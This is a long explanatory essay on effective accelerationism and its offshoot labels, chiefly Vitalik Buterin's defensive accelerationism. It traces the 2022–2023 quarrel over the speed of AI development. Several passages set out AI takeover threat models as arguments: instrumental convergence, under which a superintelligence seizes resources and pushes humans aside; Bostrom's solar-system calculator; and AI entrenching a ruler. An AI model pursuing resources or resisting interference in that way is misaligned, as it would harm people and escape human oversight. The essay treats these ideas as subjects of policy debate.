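# Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) and other offshoots of effective accelerationism

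## Effective accelerationism and the quarrel over AI speed, 2022–2023

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is an online movement that wants people to develop technology, and artificial intelligence above all, as fast as possible and with little or no regulation. It began on Twitter in May 2022, and other people soon attached its suffix to their own programmes. The most developed is defensive accelerationism (d/acc), which Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum, proposed in November 2023. He wanted to speed up the technologies that protect people and spread power, and to be careful with the rest. Buterin was writing during a quarrel between e/acc and people who feared fast progress in AI, and he drew on both sides.

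### The founding of e/acc

A Twitter user called Beff Jezos announced effective accelerationism in May 2022, in a post he later admitted was partly a joke, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. The account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and later founded Extropic, a start-up that designs AI chips. Forbes revealed his name in December 2023, after comparing recordings of his voice.

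His co-founder, Bayeslord, stayed anonymous. In a public audio conversation in March 2023, the two described how the movement began (diyhpl.us, *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca*, 2023). Between five and twenty people had been meeting in Twitter's audio rooms at three or four in the morning. They bonded over mocking effective altruism (EA), a movement that seeks to do the most good, and AI safety, the field that studies how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and how to prevent one. The name was a dig at EA, and Verdon credited it to an account called Zesty. Bayeslord thought vagueness had helped the idea spread, because the founders had put out a few principles and skipped the long rebuttals, which left critics little to attack. Verdon also said, more earnestly, that talented friends of his had become depressed about the future after reading predictions of AI doom, and that he wanted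 a culture that would make them build things again.

The fullest early statement is beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022. It advises letting the market find out what a new technology is good for, on the grounds that no central authority can know enough to do better. In this account, regulators work from crude models of a very complicated system, and the information they get degrades on its way up to them. If the people at the top are corrupt, nothing below can correct the fault. Authorities also like to reduce variety, because a uniform system is easier to manage. Against this, the notes cite Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In their version, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. Verdon applied this to companies, products, cultures and policies. His example in the March 2023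 conversation was Covid. He said, without giving figures, that American states had tried many policies and found a sensible balance sooner than China, which had bet on one national policy.

Verdon based all this on thermodynamics. He claimed that the universe favours forms of matter, such as life and markets, that capture and use more energy, and that people should therefore help this process along. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* calls this step from "is" to "ought" an elementary fallacy. The philosophical ancestor was Nick Land, whose earlier accelerationism had already treated capitalism as a form of intelligence.

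E/acc also differed from ordinary enthusiasm for technology because it had, in the words of the notes, "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. Verdon expected intelligence to move into non-biological hardware in order to spread to the stars, and he compared attachment to the human form with the old belief that the sun goes round the earth.

E/acc had no membership, and Santiago Cortés wrote in *E/acc rising* that it called itself leaderless. People joined by adding "e/acc" to their Twitter names. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, both did so. Supporters mocked their opponents as "doomers", who expect AI to end in catastrophe, and "decels", who want to slow it.

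### The case for caution

The literature on the fears that e/acc mocked was about twenty years old, and much of its vocabulary came from *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A terrible war falls outside the definition if humanity can recover from it. Bostrom argued that people have learned to manage ordinary dangers by trial and error, a method that is useless when the first error is final. His definition also makes permanent stagnation an existential disaster, because a civilisation that stopped developing technology for good would have lost its potential.

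Bostrom's list of dangers included superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking. In this scenario, its makers give it a badly chosen goal, and it pursues that goal without malice but with abilities nobody can match. In his example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked.

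By 2023 many people in AI safety thought that research to make AI more capable was outpacing research to align it, that is, to give it goals compatible with human values. According to Truthdig, they reasoned that if capability research produced artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with the broad abilities of a human mind, before alignment research succeeded, everyone would probably die. They concluded that capability research had to slow down until safety research caught up, and that governments were the obvious choice to enforce this.

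This view went public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause work on anything more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than a thousand people signed at the outset, including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, and Elon Musk. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement on the "risk of extinction from AI", which leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed. The New Atlantis argues that the accelerationists were really reacting to technologists asking for limits on their own work before it had done any demonstrable harm.

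Slowing everything down is one response to a dangerous technology. Another starts from the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with how hard it is to protect, given the technology of the time. Inventions can shift this balance. Bostrom thought that a self-replicating nanobot able to destroy the biosphere would be considerably easier to build than a worldwide defence against it, which implied a period when anyone with the technology could do terrible damage. In a real case from biology, Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox with 100 percent mortality, and even among vaccinated mice it killed half.

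Bostrom doubted that bans could close such gaps. Somebody will probably develop any feasible technology with large commercial potential, and with something like a self-replicating nanobot, a single breach could be enough. But people can influence how fast technologies arrive and perhaps in what order. He called this policy differential technological development. People should try to "retard the implementation of dangerous technologies" and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For nanotechnology, this meant having defences in place before many independent powers could attack. For biotechnology, it meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons as long as possible. He counted advances that helped attack and defence equally as neutral for security, unless responsible countries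 made them. The "d" in Buterin's d/acc would later stand for "differential", among other words.

The principle does not specify how fast AI should be developed. In 2002 Bostrom wanted superintelligence early, because he thought humanity would have to face its dangers eventually and superintelligence could help with the other risks. He also wanted better surveillance, which would make regulation easier to enforce. He argued that if a country refused to regulate a sufficiently dangerous technology, other states might have to use force against it.

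### The fear of central control

This readiness to watch and coerce alarmed e/acc's founders. Bayeslord traced part of the movement's origin to a later paper by Bostrom on the "vulnerable world hypothesis", which holds that some technologies may destroy civilisation by default unless societies take extraordinary measures. In Bayeslord's admittedly loose paraphrase, the remedy was a global panopticon with predictive policing and a world government. Bayeslord took the paper seriously when it appeared in 2019, and it seemed more realistic after the pandemic and after people such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent effective altruist, began to gain political influence.

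On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023 (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon used his opponents' own term and called the concentration of AI in very few hands one of the biggest existential risks. He thought the worst case was an alliance between government and the companies that control the flow of information. He said that history is full of centralised power doing horrible things, whereas fear of rogue AI drew on science fiction. He used to ask doomers to lay out the sequence of events that would lead to extinction and estimate the probability of each step, and very often he found a step that was highly unlikely or physically impossible. Elsewhere he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AGI at zero or near zero.

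Verdon saw competition as the safeguard. OpenAI already faced rivals in Anthropic, xAI, Meta and the French company Mistral, and he expected more to emerge as long as everyone had access to the models. Many accelerationists therefore wanted companies to publish advanced AI for anyone to run. Truthdig compares this reasoning, that the defence against one dangerous AGI is a thousand good ones, to the American gun lobby's. Verdon also suspected that established AI companies found talk of doom useful because it could justify rules that kept competitors out. He had a commercial stake of his own in Extropic, which had raised about $14 million, according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024). The article describes Extropic's work as a way to bring about AGI quickly and keep it beyond the control of any single corporation or government.

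Verdon's historical evidence is good evidence about tyranny but weak evidence about human extinction, which has no past cases. His argument from variety similarly relies on cases where failure was survivable. Markets adapt because some firms fail and others carry on, and American states could learn from one another's Covid policies because no state's mistake was fatal to the whole country. If one actor's error could kill everybody, more variety means more chances to make it. Bostrom, for his part, offered no chain of probabilities in 2002. He thought it misguided to put the combined chance of existential disaster below 25 percent, and he called this a subjective opinion.

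The accelerationists had the stronger case on control. A pause that bound every laboratory in the world would need intrusive monitoring, which would give a great deal of power to whoever ran it. Bostrom's own recommendations show that this worry had a basis.

The two camps also agreed on more than their insults suggested. Bayeslord complained about people who said that e/acc opposed alignment research, and called "reliability engineering" valuable work. Truthdig, which is hostile to both sides, describes the quarrel as a family dispute, because e/acc and the wing of EA most concerned with the far future both want civilisation to grow enormously and spread into space, and both accept that its future members may not be biological. They disagreed about how likely AGI is to end in disaster and about whether governments should step in. A person could take the danger seriously and still distrust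 governments to manage it.

### Andreessen's manifesto and the OpenAI dispute

The argument reached a much larger public in the autumn of 2023. Andreessen, who co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm a16z, had joined a conversation with e/acc's founders that March. He called himself an "un-ironic accelerationist" and asked whether that made him e/acc. He complained that economic growth had stagnated since the 1970s, and said that without growth, politics becomes a fight over how to divide what there is. Verdon told him he was exactly right.

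On 16 October 2023 he published a much longer statement, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). It argued that growth is the source of everything good, that only technology can sustain it because populations are shrinking and natural resources are limited, and that more technology can solve any material problem. He claimed that slowing AI would lead to deaths and called deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder", but he did not account for deaths that AI might cause. Under the heading "The Enemy", he listed "existential risk", "tech ethics", "risk management" and the precautionary principle among the names of what he described as a sixty-year campaign to demoralise society. The manifesto closes with a list of "patron saints", on which @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord come first.

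Andreessen adopted only part of e/acc. Verdon looked forward to non-biological successors, while Andreessen insisted that people would always be the masters of technology. But he, too, treated technology as a single thing that the world needs more of. He approvingly quoted an American atomic energy commissioner who in 1953 praised the split atom as both a weapon and a tool for construction, and he did not ask whether some inventions should arrive before others.

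Andreessen had described his creed as neither political nor utopian. Meyer (2023) rejected both claims the day after the manifesto appeared, in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*. That October, the columnist Ezra Klein, whom Fortune (2023) quotes among e/acc's critics, argued that people who hold so much of society in contempt will turn the public against growth and delay the future they want.

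In November the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within a week, and three of the directors, Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats. Much of the press described this as a victory of accelerationists over effective altruists. That account fits Altman poorly, because he had argued that governments should regulate projects to build AGI, which e/acc strongly opposed, and Truthdig concludes that he still partly belonged to the safety camp. The affair nonetheless brought the phrase "effective accelerationism" into the mainstream, as Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* observes, and did so as the name of one of two sides. Buterin published his essay before the end of the month.

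## How "/acc" became a suffix for online identities

By the time Buterin published his essay, "e/acc" was familiar on Twitter, and people had already begun to change its first letter. Users put the tag in their profile bio or after their display name, where it appears beside everything they post. Anyone can add it, and it shows readers which side the user is on. Someone who accepts only part of the creed can replace the "e" to mark the disagreement while keeping the connection to e/acc.

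Twitter users were used to reading bios as signals of identity. Pathak, Madani and Joseph (2021) called the phrases in bios that signal a user's social identity "personal identifiers". Few ordinary users chose political ones. Pew Research Center's *Jobs, hobbies top the list of things U.S. adults put in their Twitter profiles* (2022) found that Americans were much more likely to mention their occupation or hobbies. With an "e/acc" tag, users could announce a position and also hint that they built things for a living. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and an editor at the AI publication The Gradient, told Santiago Cortés that people who felt strongly aligned with the movement tied their identity to being "builders" or founders.

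One Twitter user joked that the tag was "pronouns for tech people", and the comparison has some merit. In an analysis of active American accounts from 2015 to mid-2022, Jones, of Stony Brook University, found that lists of preferred pronouns had become much more common in bios and tended to appear alongside words associated with the left, so readers could guess a good deal about a stranger from a few characters. Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared the tech labels to naming one's university in a bio, since people like to belong to something that reflects well on them; e/acc also gave those who adopted it a common enemy.

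Some people were called e/acc before they adopted the label. In diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), the transcript of a public audio conversation that March, a participant called Amjad recalled that people would reply to his posts by saying they were e/acc. He then read the founders' texts and found that they explained the world in ways he already understood. Bayeslord similarly said that the movement spread quickly because the beliefs had existed before the name and there was huge demand for "being allowed to be optimistic".

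The musician Grimes, who had joined the conversation to argue with the founders, said that memes dividing everyone into doomers and accelerationists were damaging the debate. She described meeting people at parties who apologised at length for sounding like doomers when they only wanted researchers to understand how AI models work. She also said she had begged a powerful lobbyist not to push for regulation because of things e/acc's founders had posted. She wanted "a middle way", and several of the later labels were attempts to provide one.

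### An old form with a new meaning

Accelerationists were already using one-letter tags on blogs and Twitter in the 2010s. Nick Land's followers took r/acc, for "right", and their opponents took l/acc, for "left", according to 421's *A Guide to Understanding Accelerationism, the Ideology of the Apocalypse*. A third camp, u/acc, for "unconditional", held that nobody could steer acceleration in either direction.

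Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)* dates the earliest known posts about e/acc to 31 May and 1 June 2022. Three accounts, including @BasedBeff, took credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". On 31 May, one of the three, writing as "swarthy", also published a newsletter that defined effective accelerationism at length, about six weeks before the founders' better-known notes. Swarthy explained that the term meant neither effective altruism nor right-accelerationism.

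In the older tags, the letter stood for a view about capitalism, which these writers thought was speeding up whether anyone wanted it to or not. They did not think anything needed accelerating. After 2022 the suffix came to mean "speed this up", and the letters in front of it named the thing to speed up or the reason for doing so. Veterans disliked the change. According to 421, people who select some technologies and discard others are no longer talking about accelerationism. The political scientist Samo Burja, quoted in The New Atlantis, sighed when e/acc launched that the word was now "just a buzzword". But losing the theory made the suffix much easier to borrow, because anyone with a cause could now use it without having read Land.

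### What the variants changed

On 7 September 2023 the Twitter user @tekbog posted, "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks". In software, a fork is a copy of a program that other developers take in a new direction. That December Santiago Cortés counted at least seven forks of e/acc. Many such labels were only ever names. Of those with a traceable author and a stated meaning, some changed e/acc's goal, some narrowed it to one field of technology, some applied it to another region, and some were jokes.

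The best-known variant that changes the goal is d/acc. It dates from 27 November 2023, when Buterin (2023) argued in *My techno-optimism* that the direction of technology matters as well as its pace. In June 2024, *Eu/acc wants to show European tech isn’t just a meme* (Wanat, 2024) reported that the investor Entrepreneur First had recently launched a programme in Britain under the closely related name def/acc, for "defensive acceleration". The label bio/acc instead narrows the field to biotechnology.

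Two people founded the regional variant, eu/acc, within about a month of each other. The first was levelsio, a Dutch internet entrepreneur, who announced it on Twitter on 29 April 2024 as a European version of e/acc with the slogan "Innovate, don't regulate". He had spent years in Asia and America, and he found Europe more stagnant each time he came back. In *eu/acc AMA*, on the website Product Hunt, he blamed EU rules that a billion-dollar corporation can hire lawyers to handle but a one-person start-up cannot.

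eu/acc's *Manifesto* turns this complaint into twelve demands. Businesses with revenues below €10 million would be exempt from the EU's data protection law and its AI Act, and new companies would pay no corporate tax for three years. Other demands include more nuclear power, looser rules on stock options and English as the Union's primary language.

Andreas Klinger, an angel investor, launched a separate eu/acc manifesto with other founders in May 2024, and by mid-June he had gathered 2,000 people on the chat platform Discord. He told Wanat that the worst problem was that business law and tax differed between the 27 member states. An American founder can close a deal with an investor in another state by sending a document to sign online, while a German founder needs notaries. Klinger and levelsio both wanted a single European company form. Levelsio's version would have a 28th set of rules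 and its own courts, and a firm based in any member state could choose it.

Eu/acc kept e/acc's optimism and hostility to regulation but dropped most of the rest. Two of its twelve demands concern AI, and none concerns thermodynamics or non-biological minds. The two movements also differ on central government. Verdon praised variety among jurisdictions in his founding argument, whereas levelsio favours a federal Europe and thinks the EU's present institutions give federalism a bad name. Verdon nonetheless posted the tag approvingly in June 2024, and Andreessen added a heart-eyed emoji in December.

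Cute/acc is the most substantial of the joke variants. In *Cute Accelerationism*, Amy Ireland and Maya B. Kronic use the vocabulary of otaku, devoted fans of Japanese popular culture, to examine what acceleration does to people's sense of self. 421 describes it as an ideological shitpost, but also as more faithful to the older theory than e/acc or d/acc. Others mocked the word "effective" in e/acc's name. A commenter on Language Log's *Effective X* (2023) relayed @cmuratori's proposal for "Effective Effectivism", which would create ideologies with "effective" in the title that are actually effective at something. Hunter Horsfall used the suffix without a letter to name a podcast, *The /acc Cast*, though its outlook is that of d/acc.

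### h/acc and the human objection

The label h/acc, for acceleration that puts humans at the centre, has left almost no record. It has no known manifesto, group or event, no datable first post, and no known text explaining whether the "h" stands for "human", "humanist" or "human-centred". The objection behind it is much better documented, because several people argued, without using the label, that e/acc did not care whether humans or their machines inherited the future.

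Grimes made this objection in March 2023, in the conversation with e/acc's founders. She said that before she had children, she had been ready to accept AI overlords as long as some kind of consciousness survived. Now she wanted to "fight for humans", most of whom did not know what was happening and had not consented to it. She suggested slowing AI slightly and accelerating human intelligence instead, through better schools, genetic selection and devices that connect brains to computers. She still wanted AI in medicine and science, but she worried about AGI, which she compared to setting a god free without any thought.

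Verdon agreed that enhancing humans was a "massive opportunity" and encouraged Grimes to work on it. But he called e/acc "substrate agnostic" and wanted to accelerate the other paths too, with markets determining how much investment each received. Grimes replied that capitalism is not intelligent, and Verdon answered that it is a form of AI. Grimes held that any plan had to ensure human survival and that people had to enforce this requirement deliberately, whereas Verdon treated human enhancement as one investment among several, so money would go to machines instead if investors found them more useful.

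Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, put the objection more harshly. In a remark that Language Log quotes from Business Insider, he said that effective altruists and e/acc were mostly the same people and disagreed only about whether human extinction was a problem. That is unfair to Verdon, who told Grimes that he wanted "AIs that work for humans". The remark describes the logic of substrate neutrality better than the beliefs of most people who used the tag.

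Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again*, from November 2023, draws the same distinction. It argues that anyone who takes AGI seriously must see that accelerating it means replacing humanity, but that many people who adopted the e/acc tag did not take it seriously and used AGI as a political totem. When the author pressed accelerationists on the point, some said that technology had always been good and showed little curiosity about how anyone would control AI. Others accepted extinction and wanted to continue.

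The essay treats Land as the strongest opponent. He holds that capitalism's intelligence runs on human beings only for now, and that any attempt to keep the system serving human purposes will lose because competition rewards intelligence. Starting from the same premise about competition, the essay argues that competition works through small units that look after themselves, so people who sacrifice their lives to the general progress of intelligence should lose out to people who pursue their own plans. It advises readers to stop serving global causes, including AI safety, and to recover their own agency. This is a good argument against devoting one's life to the progress of intelligence, but it doesn't help people if machines become the better competitors, and the essay concedes that nothing may be able to stop that. There is no sign that its author or readers took up the h/acc label.

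The closest thing to a founding text is Alliance for the Future's *The Case for Human Centered Acceleration*, an undated statement that does not use the tag either. The Washington non-profit says in *About Us* that it formed to oppose "the escalating panic around AI". Its statement reaches nearly the opposite conclusion from Grimes's. It argues that faster progress in AI is itself pro-human, because AI will extend what people can do, and that society can deal with misuse as it arises through "iterative fixes". It does not mention the possibility that machines might replace people. Siefring's *The Most Pro-Human Position on Artificial Intelligence* likewise argues that the way to defend human dignity is to guide progress, not freeze it.

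So "human-centred" could mean slowing AI down or refusing to slow it down. Almost everyone in the debate, including Andreessen, claimed to be on the side of humans, so the "h" did not distinguish one camp from another. This may be why h/acc never grew into a programme. Buterin's label was more usable because it came with a way to sort technologies by whether they help people defend themselves.

At least one human-first group preferred Vitalik Buterin's d/acc to h/acc. The Holonym Foundation set out to advance technologies that "defend humanism", and its charter, human.tech's *The Covenant of Humanistic Technology*, adopts d/acc as the goal. The foundation held the launch at a ten-day gathering in Patagonia with 25 builders, artists, activists and researchers. Human.tech's *A Covenant for Collective Stewardship of Human-Aligned Technology* offers grants of up to $10,000 for work that the project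 accepts, and human.tech's *What is d/acc* (2026) was still promoting the label in January 2026. H/acc, which had much the same concern, never acquired a text, an event or a budget.

### Whether the labels are only branding

Many observers saw the whole family of labels as marketing. Citation Needed argues that both effective altruism and e/acc let people easily brand themselves as deep-thinking do-gooders. Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen's e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, observes that the sort of founder who used to display a bored ape, a cartoon traded as a crypto token, now displays "e/acc". todepond's *e/acc towards what?* calls it a "gang sign" and says the movement never said what it wanted to accelerate towards. Xenogothic, a blogger who had written about u/acc in the 2010s, dismisses e/acc in *Effective Accelerationism* as a "rebranding" of market optimism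 for the age of AI. Bashir asks why people can't simply have opinions without naming each one.

Some of the trade around eu/acc fits this description. Its Telegram channel advertised embroidered T-shirts and "make europe great again" caps. In *EU accelerationism*, a seller called franciscocordoba invited entrepreneurs and investors to become "founding fathers" of eu/acc for $1,299 a month, in return for a 30-second advertisement each in a documentary about European start-ups.

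Money alone is therefore poor evidence that a label has substance. It matters more whether the money pays for the work the label names, and whether the people using the label have committed to anything specific enough to fail. Putting "e/acc" in a display name commits a person to nothing, and h/acc had no programme to join. Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme, by contrast, set out to support technologies that defend against large threats to society, and outsiders can check whether it did. Eu/acc's twelve demands are also specific enough to judge.

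Levelsio says that the former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi asked for his recommendations while preparing a report on European competitiveness, and included them in the version published in September 2024. In January 2025 the European Commission turned many of the report's proposals into a plan called the Competitiveness Compass. In April it announced that it would cut back the data protection law and was considering lighter obligations under the AI Act. Eu/acc says that work on easing the burden for start-ups is under way "based on eu/acc's recommendations".

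That is an overstatement. Draghi already had his assignment when Klinger wrote to him in the spring of 2024, and Klinger had raised the grievance in a talk on European standardisation about fifteen years earlier, long before the label existed. Given this sequence of events, eu/acc may have had some influence, but the Commission might have done the same things without it. levelsio was more modest on Product Hunt, where he said that these were "just reports" and that Europe needed changes in the law.

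His readers there disputed the demands. One wrote that most Europeans want the data protection law and that eu/acc should attack the paperwork instead. That reader also objected to treating people who do not want to found a company as second class. Another doubted that anyone could persuade 27 governments to change their taxes and company law together, and a third rejected the demand for English.

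## Vitalik Buterin's case for defensive acceleration, November 2023

The OpenAI dispute was one of the events that prompted Buterin to write *My techno-optimism*. He said so in an interview recorded in March 2024 with Rob Wiblin, who presents the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with roots in effective altruism. Earlier in 2023 he had sensed that many people working on Ethereum no longer knew the point of their work while AI was moving so fast. He also wanted to check that his beliefs about cryptocurrency and about AI safety did not rest on contradictory assumptions. *Vitalik is the public intellectual the tech world needs right now* (Roberts, 2023) gives the essay's length as 10,000 words. Buterin took comments from both sides of the quarrel, and his acknowledgements name Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had warned of AI catastrophe for years, and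 Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen's firm.

### The bear and the fork

Buterin sets out his position with three drawings near the top of the essay. They adapt an internet meme of a boy at a fork in the road, with a bright castle down one branch and a dark castle under storm clouds down the other. The anti-technology drawing has a single road, with safety behind the boy and the dark castle ahead, so he should stop. The accelerationist drawing also has a single road, but it leads to the bright castle, and a bear is chasing the boy and will kill him if he slows down. The drawing of Buterin's own view has both the bear and the fork, so the boy must keep moving and choose the right branch.

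The bear represents the harm done by delay. Buterin's main evidence for that harm is a chart of life expectancy since 1900 in rich and poor countries. Both world wars, the Spanish flu and China's Great Leap Forward are visible on it, but their effects are small compared with the rise over the whole century. He adds that attempts to restrain growth have also done harm, and traces China's one-child policy and forced sterilisations in India to predictions in the 1970s that people would exhaust the earth's resources. On medicine he sides with e/acc. He complains that bioethics too often treats 20 deaths in a failed experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. He is uneasy even about slowing a single industry, because the others depend on it.

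The chart supports a presumption in favour of technology in general, but it cannot show whether any particular technology is beneficial. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, a largely sympathetic commentary, Nielsen (2023) points out that people have sometimes made progress by giving up a technology, such as asbestos.

Buterin uses environmental history to explain why he draws a fork. He treats climate change as the great exception to a century of improvement, then looks at how people dealt with earlier pollution, such as London's 1952 smog. Newer technology often repairs the damage done by older technology, but he denies that this happens automatically. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap because decades of public concern led engineers to work on them and companies and governments to fund the research. He credits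 these successes to deliberate action rather than the "techno-capital machine", an accelerationist term for markets and technology driving each other forward.

Buterin disagrees with Verdon and Andreessen, who trusted the market to choose the direction of technology. He holds that the pursuit of profit will not find the right directions on its own, but he does not say how to change it. Nielsen thinks this is the essay's main gap. Safety and security are often public goods, which markets undersupply because nobody can charge everyone who benefits. Nielsen says that the makers of the Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created, and that the world would be better off in the long run if they had made ten times the profit.

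The environmental cases also involved trial and error, which Bostrom thought useless against existential risks, so Buterin needs a different argument for AI.

### Why he makes an exception of AI

Buterin places AI in a small class of events that includes the origin of life, the rise of multicellular organisms and the moment when humans surpassed monkeys. People who dismiss worries about AI tend to compare it instead to the printing press, the telephone and the wheel, which upset the existing order and turned out well. But if AI is "a new type of mind" that may soon overtake our own, the good record of those earlier tools is a poor guide to how AI will turn out.

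Buterin's worst case is extinction. He borrows the AI safety argument of instrumental convergence, which holds that more resources and better protection against interference usually help an agent reach its goal, whatever that goal is. The earth is full of resources, and humans could interfere, so a superintelligence with almost any goal would have a motive to push them aside. Buterin calls this speculative but thinks an argument that has survived more than a decade of scrutiny deserves some worry. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10 percent on average. His own estimate was around 10 percent in 2023 and 8 or 9 percent when he spoke to Wiblin.

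Buterin argues that even a superintelligence that treated people kindly might leave them with nothing to decide. When he asked people for a depiction of a future with superintelligent AI that they would want to live in, by far the most common answer was Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which machines called Minds look after humans and run everything. Buterin thinks the humans in these books are pets. In Star Trek people still command the computers, but he doubts that this could last, because civilisations that let the machines decide would outperform those that did not. He compares a person in charge of a superintelligence to an eight-year-old who legally owns an adult slave but would soon be talked into signing a release.

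Nielsen finds this plausible but too sweeping. His counterexample is chess, which is fiercely competitive and which computers play far better than people do, yet they show no sign of taking over the world championship. But that is because people don't let computers enter, and nobody is in a position to exclude them from business or war.

AI could also keep a ruler in power forever. Buterin quotes a Chinese proverb, "the sky is high, the emperor is far away". Despots used to have limited reach and attention, so opponents always had somewhere to regroup. Modern transport greatly extended a ruler's reach, and AI may remove the limit on attention. Buterin told Wiblin that Russian authorities let a protest happen, identify the participants with cameras and facial recognition, and knock on their doors at two in the morning days or months later. In the essay, he notes that OpenAI served over a hundred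 million customers with 500 employees, and he fears that similar tools would let an elite of 500, or a board of five, subjugate a whole country. Robot armies would remove another check on rulers, because human soldiers can refuse orders.

Because of this third fear, Buterin rejects many of the usual remedies for the first. He complains of seeing "far too many plans to save the world" that give a few people extreme and opaque power in the hope that they use it well. His example is OpenAI's board, which had just tried to fire Altman based on information it would not share. He similarly objects to e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons, which seems to him to require betting that America will always be both the strongest power and a good one.

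### Why easy defence favours freedom

Buterin wants a way to reduce danger that does not depend on a trustworthy ruler. He starts from the offence-defence balance. Where attack is hard, fewer people die and less wealth is destroyed, which is reason enough to want such a world. He also makes the less familiar claim that free and democratic government does better under those conditions.

His leading example is Switzerland, which leaves much power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits clever politics for part of its survival and mountains for most of the rest. Mountains also sheltered the stateless peoples of Zomia, a highland region of South-East Asia that the anthropologist James C. Scott studied. On the open steppes of Eurasia, by contrast, people had to conquer or be conquered. He also draws on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts sea powers, which tend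 towards trade and openness, with land powers. Buterin hopes inventors can deliberately create the kind of protection that some places got from geography by accident, and make the world, as he put it to Wiblin, look more like mountains and rivers.

These are illustrations, and he does not test them against counter-examples, such as mountainous countries with bad governments. The British Empire, one of the sea powers he mentioned to Wiblin, was safe at home but still conquered a large part of the world.

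Buterin's second argument comes from his own experience and does not depend on geography. Gitcoin, an Ethereum funding scheme, divides a pot of money among projects according to how many people give to each one and how much. When some of the highest earners turned out to be Twitter influencers whom part of the community disliked, Buterin proposed letting users pay a dollar to reduce what a project received. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups find it much harder to respond to harms together than to reward what they like, and that even democratic organisations therefore tend to leave punishment to a small central board.

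Defensive technology reduces how often anybody has to make that kind of decision. If computers are secure, governments have less need to invade people's privacy to catch hackers. If vaccines arrive quickly, nobody has to hunt down the people who spread the disease. If users can block what they dislike, they have less reason to fight over censorship. Each protection that works without an enforcer removes one reason to have a powerful enforcer, and this mechanism makes the argument stronger than the one from Switzerland. Buterin accepts that the approach does not work everywhere, and says he would not want a world where everyone has to wear body armour.

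### What the "d" stands for

The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. Buterin asks readers to start with defence, which the other terms narrow or broaden.

Buterin considers decentralisation necessary because defences can also serve the powerful. A national camera network, for example, may protect people from criminals and also make the government impossible to remove. He therefore prefers protections that people can use without relying on a large central body. He uses "democracy" to cover tools that help a group find points of agreement, such as Pol.is, which picks out statements that opposed camps both accept. He concedes that calling these tools defensive is "shoehorning", and suggests "democracy acceleration" instead. His other examples range from air filters to cryptography, and he sorts them by whether they protect bodies, infrastructure,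 computers or people's grasp of the facts.

"Differential" refers to the order in which technologies arrive. Buterin acknowledges that this idea has roots in the literature of effective altruism, and he points readers to *Differential technology development*, a 2022 Oxford paper by Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues. They note that some technologies reduce the risks of others or offer a safer substitute, and they take low-emission energy as their model. They propose that governments and funders use this by changing the relative timing of technologies, and they think the approach is especially promising for AI and synthetic biology.

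Buterin adds a condition about power. Bostrom's original version of the principle came with a call for better surveillance. A system that watched everyone and caught every would-be terrorist might do very well on a test that counts only risk, but it fails Buterin's test because whoever ran it could rule permanently. Buterin also wants to persuade the engineers who choose what to build, whereas Sandbrink and colleagues write mainly for those who fund or regulate research.

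The four words can conflict. A vaccine that only two factories in the world can make is defensive but centralised. An open-weight AI model, which anyone can download and run, spreads power to attackers as well as defenders. Buterin does not say which word should take priority in such cases. He admits that some technologies are hard to classify, though he calls nuclear weapons offensive and nuclear power neutral, and he comments that "freedom" also has blurred edges but is still a useful idea. Nielsen expects classification to be harder than this, because many countries with nuclear weapons have described them as defensive, and a state can kill people by withholding a vaccine. He suggests that it is often clearer to ask whose interest a technology serves, though people deceive themselves about that too.

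The combination of safety and freedom has persisted under different wording. *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026) discusses "sanctuary technology", meaning systems that keep people safe without taking away their freedom to act.

### Monopoly or delay

Buterin acknowledges that none of this would stop a superintelligence. He first considers the plan he associates with many people who fear AI, which is to put one international body in charge of developing it. One version is a "multinational AGI consortium", which he thinks would turn into a minimal world government if it succeeded. Another is the "pivotal act", in which an AI does one thing that makes the world permanently safer and then leaves humans in charge.

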